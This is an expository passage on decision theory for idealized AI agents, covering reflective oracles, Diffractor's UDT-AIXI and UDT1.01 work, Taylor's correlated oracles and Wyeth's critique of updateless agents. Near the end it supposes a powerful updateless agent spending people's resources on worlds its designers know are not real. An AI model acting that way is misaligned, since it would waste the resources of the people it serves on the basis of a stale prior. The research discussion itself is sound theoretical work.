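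This proof needs the freedom to fill in the rest. Consider a program S that reads the entries for M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and outputs 0 as soon as it finds a 1. Let Dₙ be the distribution that always gives the table whose only 1 is the entry for Mₙ. Under every Dₙ, S outputs 0 with probability 1. But as n grows, these distributions converge to one that always gives a table of zeros, on which S runs forever. If the oracle had to match the probability of output 0 exactly, the required value would jump from 1 to 0 in the limit, and the graph would not be closed. An exact fixed point might still exist, but Kakutani's theorem can't supply it in this way.

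### What such an oracle would still lack

Such an oracle gives consistent answers in the matching game, but it still has the problem that made the cache fail. The requirement fixes the probability of each entry but not how the entries are correlated. Suppose a policy program P tosses a fair coin, and an environment program N reads T(P) and reports it as the next observation. Both entries must then be 1 with probability ½. The requirement is met if they always agree, but also if they always differ. An agent that looked up its next observation in the table could then read "you answered 1" even though every query to its policy returns 0.

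No table T can have, for every program M, an entry T(M) equal to what M would output using T, because L always outputs the opposite of T(L). A designer could require this only for selected programs, and would have to say which.

The agent also can't reliably use the oracle to compare expected rewards. If action 1 is worth 0.6 and action 0 is worth 0.5, then the program E outputs 1 with probability 0.55. A reflective oracle compares this probability with ½, so the agent always takes action 1. A table provides only a single draw, T(E), so an agent that followed it would take the worse action with probability 0.45. Looking up many slightly altered copies of E might not help, because each table might give all the copies the same entry.

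Threshold questions would restore the comparison. A table can have an entry for each pair (M, p), with the same two rules as before, and the fixed-point proof needs little change. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a 2015 workshop whose participants had already considered a distribution over deterministic oracles of this sort. When agents use this distribution to play a game, they reach what the report calls a joint Nash equilibrium. The players' actions may be correlated, but each player's action must be a best response to the overall distribution of the others' actions, ignoring any correlation with its own.

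In the two-player stag hunt described earlier, suppose both players hunt stag half the time and both hunt rabbit the other half. A player that ignores this correlation expects the other to hunt stag with probability ½, so it values hunting stag at 2.5 and hunting rabbit at 1.5. Hunting rabbit is then a mistake, so this is not a joint Nash equilibrium. But whenever one player hunts rabbit, the other does too, so a player would not gain by switching to stag alone.

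### The result that Diffractor withdrew

A correlated equilibrium accounts for this. A mediator draws an outcome from a known distribution and tells each player only its own move. No player gains by disobeying, given what it was told. The half-and-half plan in the stag hunt is a correlated equilibrium.

Diffractor ends the post by saying that an earlier result about oracles and correlated equilibria is wrong because its proof did not check compactness. Diffractor does not name the earlier post, but the description fits one by Jessica Taylor that defines a correlated version of reflective oracles. Taylor takes a finite set of programs that always halt. Each program outputs a question, which is a finite list of options, and the oracle should name an option with the highest expected value. The oracle draws all its answers from a joint distribution, and any answer it gives with positive probability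 must be correct conditional on the oracle giving that answer. To avoid liar paradoxes, a question may not depend on the oracle's answer to that same question. Taylor proves that such distributions exist and that, for questions about players' best moves, they correspond exactly to correlated equilibria.

Diffractor's objection identifies a gap in Taylor's proof as written. Taylor lets answers be any natural numbers, and the set of distributions over natural numbers is not compact. But each program outputs one fixed list, so only finitely many answers to it can be correct. Restricting the oracle to those answers leaves a finite product of compact sets, and the proof then works. Diffractor accepts the result for finitely many players with finitely many moves, which is the case Taylor's theorem covers. The objection would also fail for infinitely many programs, provided that each question had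 finitely many options and their expected values varied continuously with the distribution.

Taylor wanted these distributions because they form a convex set, while ordinary reflective oracles do not. In the matching game, for example, q can be 0, ½ or 1 but nothing in between. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, Taylor's follow-up, proves that the set of suitable distributions also has a closed graph as the game's payoffs change. This might let players reason about how their policies affect the equilibrium. The follow-up relies on the existence theorem, so its proof would also have failed if the objection had been correct.

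Taylor's later *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* also assumes finitely many programs that always halt, and leaves the infinite case open. Its oracles compare the probabilities of events conditional on other events, such as the chance of winning given each available action. To condition on an action the agent never takes, Taylor uses limits of distributions that give every possible table a positive probability. With infinitely many programs there are uncountably many tables, and no distribution can give them all positive probability.

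## What has later work done about the problem?

The series on UDT-AIXI does not seem to have gone beyond its first part. In the 2019 post, Diffractor invites readers to check back for links to later parts, but the post contains no such links. Diffractor's author page on LessWrong listed four sequences in September 2025, and none was about UDT-AIXI. One of them, *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), was a new attempt at a workable updateless agent, and set out to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but as of December 2025 the index listed only five. Those five outline the algorithm, and one of their examples rewards the kind of randomizing that Diffractor called improper in 2019.

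### The cost of choosing a whole policy

In the 2019 post, an environment could depend on the policy only by querying it. In UDT1.01, the probability of each next observation can depend in any way on the policy's probabilities. The description of the environment therefore determines which of two versions of the matching game the agent plays. The agent gets the reward with probability p² + (1 − p)² in one version, as if each answer were a fresh draw, and with certainty in the other, as if one draw served for both answers.

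This format produces too many policies to search for the best one. With two actions and two observations, a game of n steps has 2ⁿ − 1 strings on which the agent must act, so there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) deterministic policies. Three steps give the 128 policies counted earlier, five give about 2.1 billion, and ten give about 10³⁰⁸.

No cleverer search would work in every case, because for any policy, some environment gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to all others. An agent there can do little but try policies until it finds the right one. Diffractor blames the generality of this class of problems for a decade of slow progress on UDT. A standard result in learning theory is that no method does well in every possible environment, so any guarantee requires assumptions about the environment. Diffractor predicts that if anyone finds a prior over such problems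 with good provable properties, it will put most of its weight on a much narrower class. If so, the breadth that UDT-AIXI was meant to take from AIXI made it harder to prove anything about UDT-AIXI.

UDT1.01 therefore handles only a restricted class of environments. Unlike UDT1.1, it isn't designed to coordinate the agent's choices across situations. It searches for a policy that no small change would improve.

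### Local affineness

The restriction is called local affineness. An environment is locally affine if, after every history, the probability of each next observation is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the policy's probabilities. Shifting a given amount of probability from one action to another in a given situation then changes that observation's probability by the same amount, whatever the rest of the policy is.

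The one-turn matching game with fresh draws fails this test. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of a match by only 0.02, from 0.5 to 0.52, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.18. A tangent line can still approximate the game near a given policy. The line at p = 0.9, with a slope of 1.6, is accurate nearby but gives an impossible match probability of −0.62 at p = 0. Diffractor has a weaker definition that allows such values and a strong one that requires valid probabilities throughout.

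Locally affine environments take far fewer numbers to specify than arbitrary ones. For two actions, two observations and five steps, Diffractor's rough formulas give about 4,000 numbers for a locally affine environment and about 275 billion for an arbitrary one.

The assumption still does not remove the penalty for randomizing. In the two-turn matching game, a green or red light shows the first answer, and the second has to match it. With fresh draws, the light is green with probability p, and the agent gets its reward with probability p after green and 1 − p after red. Each of these probabilities is affine in p, but the expected reward sums products of them, so it is again p² + (1 − p)².

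### The Surprise Game

Diffractor makes the same point with a game in which randomizing helps. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent fights. The expected reward is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Its slope, 0.5 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/4, where the agent earns 9/16. An agent that always plays safe earns 0.5, and one that always fights earns nothing.

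The term p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent draws from the policy give "fight" and then "safe". In the 2019 post's terms, the environment queries the policy twice on the same string, once to determine the agent's action and once to determine whether the monster prepares. If the agent samples only once, the two answers agree, so every fight is against a prepared monster. The expected reward then falls to 0.5(1 − p), which is at most 0.5 and is 0.375 at p = 1/4. The best outcome requires two different answers to the same query, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

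The 2019 post treats independent answers to identical queries as a fault in the setup, but the Surprise Game depends on them, or on something equivalent. Diffractor does not present the game as a correction of the earlier post, and the two views can be reconciled. Perhaps the monster knows that the agent fights a quarter of the time but can't see the agent's coin, and tosses its own coin to decide whether to prepare. The agent could then act the same way whenever it is in the same state and still earn 9/16. But an environment of the 2019 kind, which can only query the agent, could not determine the probability of fighting from an agent that samples once, because every repeated query would return the same action.

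### Randomizing without random numbers

The agent in the Surprise Game needs an estimate of p, its own probability of fighting, to decide whether fighting is worthwhile. Diffractor has it start from a guess and compute the slope there. The slope is 0.3 at p = 0.1, so fighting slightly more often would help, and −0.3 at p = 0.4, so fighting less often would help. Repeated small steps lead to p = 1/4.

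Diffractor also describes a cruder rule, which computes the slope once and takes the action that the slope indicates. The agent fights if it thinks p is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks p is above 1/4. This can work if the agent's beliefs about p take the rule into account. Otherwise, an agent that believes p is 0.1 will certainly fight, contradicting its own belief. Diffractor's candidate is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in the way a betting market sets prices. If the price of "the agent fights" is below 1/4, the agent is going to fight, so traders buy. If the price is above 1/4, they sell. This keeps the price near 1/4, and the agent ends up fighting in about a quarter of its decisions without randomizing.

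Here the probability of 1/4 expresses uncertainty about what a computation will output, which is close to how Diffractor wanted to understand randomness in the 2019 post. How well the agent does depends on whether the monster shares that uncertainty. If the monster can predict the agent no better than the inductor can, and prepares a quarter of the time independently of the agent's choice, the agent averages 9/16. If the monster runs the agent's own computation, it gets the exact answer and prepares for every fight, so the agent receives 0.375, no better than an agent that samples once.

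In the matching game with fresh draws, the crude rule leads away from the bad equilibrium. The slope of p² + (1 − p)² is 4p − 2, which is positive above ½ and negative below it. An agent that thinks it is slightly more likely to answer *a* than *b* therefore answers *a*. This confirms its belief, and it settles on a policy that earns 1.

UDT1.01 comes from applying the crude rule to a choice between algorithms instead of a choice between actions. Diffractor separates observations that an agent can plan for in a table from the results of the agent's own long computations, which it can't list in advance. For each situation in the table, the agent chooses an algorithm to run on those results. To an earlier self that has not done the computations, the action it then takes looks random even if it is not.

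Diffractor reports a proof that mixing in a little UDT1.01 is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other algorithm, whatever the agent currently does in such a situation. This is a local result, like Taylor's about memoryless agents, and does not show that the agent finds the best policy overall. The proof needs assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong", and Diffractor could not get the algorithm to work by plugging a logical inductor straight into it.

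### Universal agents that model one another

Other researchers have continued to work on reflective oracles, which UDT-AIXI was meant to use. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and colleagues study AIXI-like agents that have to learn about each other. In his announcement, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth describes the 2025 paper as a "journal version" of *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, though no journal had yet published the 2025 paper.

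The main result is that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment with several agents. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. A solution is "limit-computable" if a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on it, even if the program can't compute how close each one is.

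Convergence to equilibrium would not by itself solve Diffractor's problem. An equilibrium can be a poor one, as in the stag hunt, and repeated queries raise a separate difficulty. In ordinary repeated play, an agent's history grows every turn, so the agent never acts twice on the same history. If it also remembers its own actions, Kuhn's theorem applies. The matching game does not meet the theorem's condition, so a guarantee for that game must specify whether the two answers come from one draw. If the oracle answers separate calls independently, as in the 2015 definition, something else has to make the answers agree.

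Wyeth and Hutter examine a different approach to self-prediction, an AIXI variant that treats actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from a universal distribution. The agent therefore predicts its own next action in the same way as it predicts its next observation. This is useful in practice because, if other agents form beliefs about what it will do, it has to model itself to model them accurately.

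A distribution over joint sequences can represent agreement between two answers. In the two-turn matching game, it could give probability ½ to "green, then *a*", probability ½ to "red, then *b*" and zero to the mismatches. But a sequence doesn't record what the agent would have done after a different observation, so such a distribution does not help with counterfactual mugging.

### Should an agent be updateless at all?

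Wyeth also argued in 2025 against building an updateless universal agent. The case for building one is that if capable agents want to modify themselves to stop updating as soon as they can, they should be built not to update in the first place. Wyeth's example is a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega offers the agent $10 on tails, and on heads pays $1,000 only if the agent would have refused the $10. An ordinary agent that learned of the offer before the toss would want to rewrite itself to refuse, while a UDT agent would not need to.

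Wyeth accepts that an agent may want to stop updating from now on, but denies that this gives it a reason to undo updates it has already made. If the agent learns that the coin landed tails before it hears of the offer, taking the $10 seems to be its best option. Wyeth also asks what the agent should do if Omega asks for money on tails and then keeps returning to ask for more because of the same toss.

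The objection is strongest against an agent with a prior like AIXI's. Suppose, for illustration, that in one 10-bit program Omega pays $20,000 to any agent whose policy is to burn $10 after seeing exactly what our world has shown it by a certain morning. AIXI drops the program once the evidence rules it out. UDT-AIXI keeps it at its original weight of 1/1,024, so by its prior, burning the money is worth about $19.53 and costs at most $10. It therefore burns the money, although its designers know that this Omega does not exist. Evidence normally reduces the influence of the starting prior, but it does not do so here. Wyeth expects that agents of this kind would fail to become powerful, and regards one that did become powerful as an alignment failure, since it would spend our resources on worlds that we know are not ours.

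In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an earlier version of the argument, Wyeth adds that Dai's theory is updateless about mathematics as well as about the world. An agent could then follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth proposes instead an agent that chooses its policy using everything it currently knows and makes commitments only from that point on. He concedes that if such an agent can rewrite itself freely, it may do so as soon as it is created, when it still knows almost nothing. Designers could withhold that ability until the agent knows roughly what they know, or try to construct a prior that makes early commitments look unattractive. Wyeth leaves open whether such a prior exists.

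Diffractor shares the worry about early commitments and tries to quantify the problem. In a locally affine environment with two actions and two observations, the influence of one situation on another is how much switching the action in the first changes the probability of the next observation in the second. Under the strong definition, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. Otherwise some policy could make them all act in the same direction, and the probability would go above 1 or below 0. An environment that severely punishes even one act of disobedience, in any situation, would break this limit.

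The limit gives less protection in histories that the agent thought improbable. Suppose that Omega's $20,000 depends on many mornings, and that burning $10 on a given morning raises the chance of payment by m. Under the prior, this increase is worth $19.53 × m. If the agent was nearly certain from the start to reach that morning, the expected cost is about $10, so m must exceed about 0.51, and burning the money can be worthwhile on at most one morning. If the prior probability of reaching each morning is only 1/1,000, the expected cost is about one cent, and burning the money can be worthwhile on more than 1,900 mornings. Under a universal prior, any long and detailed history is likely to be improbable. Diffractor acknowledges that an agent in an improbable history might defer to its past self forever, and concludes that an agent has to "update towards a good way to be updateless".

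Wyeth and Diffractor also disagree about how often problems like Newcomb's matter. Wyeth thinks the real world contains essentially none, except perhaps for people who are bad at lying about what they would do. Diffractor's examples of such problems include a lender that scans a borrower's brain for signs of honesty, an AI that reads a rival's source code, and a tired person who brushes their teeth because every future self in the same position will decide the same way.
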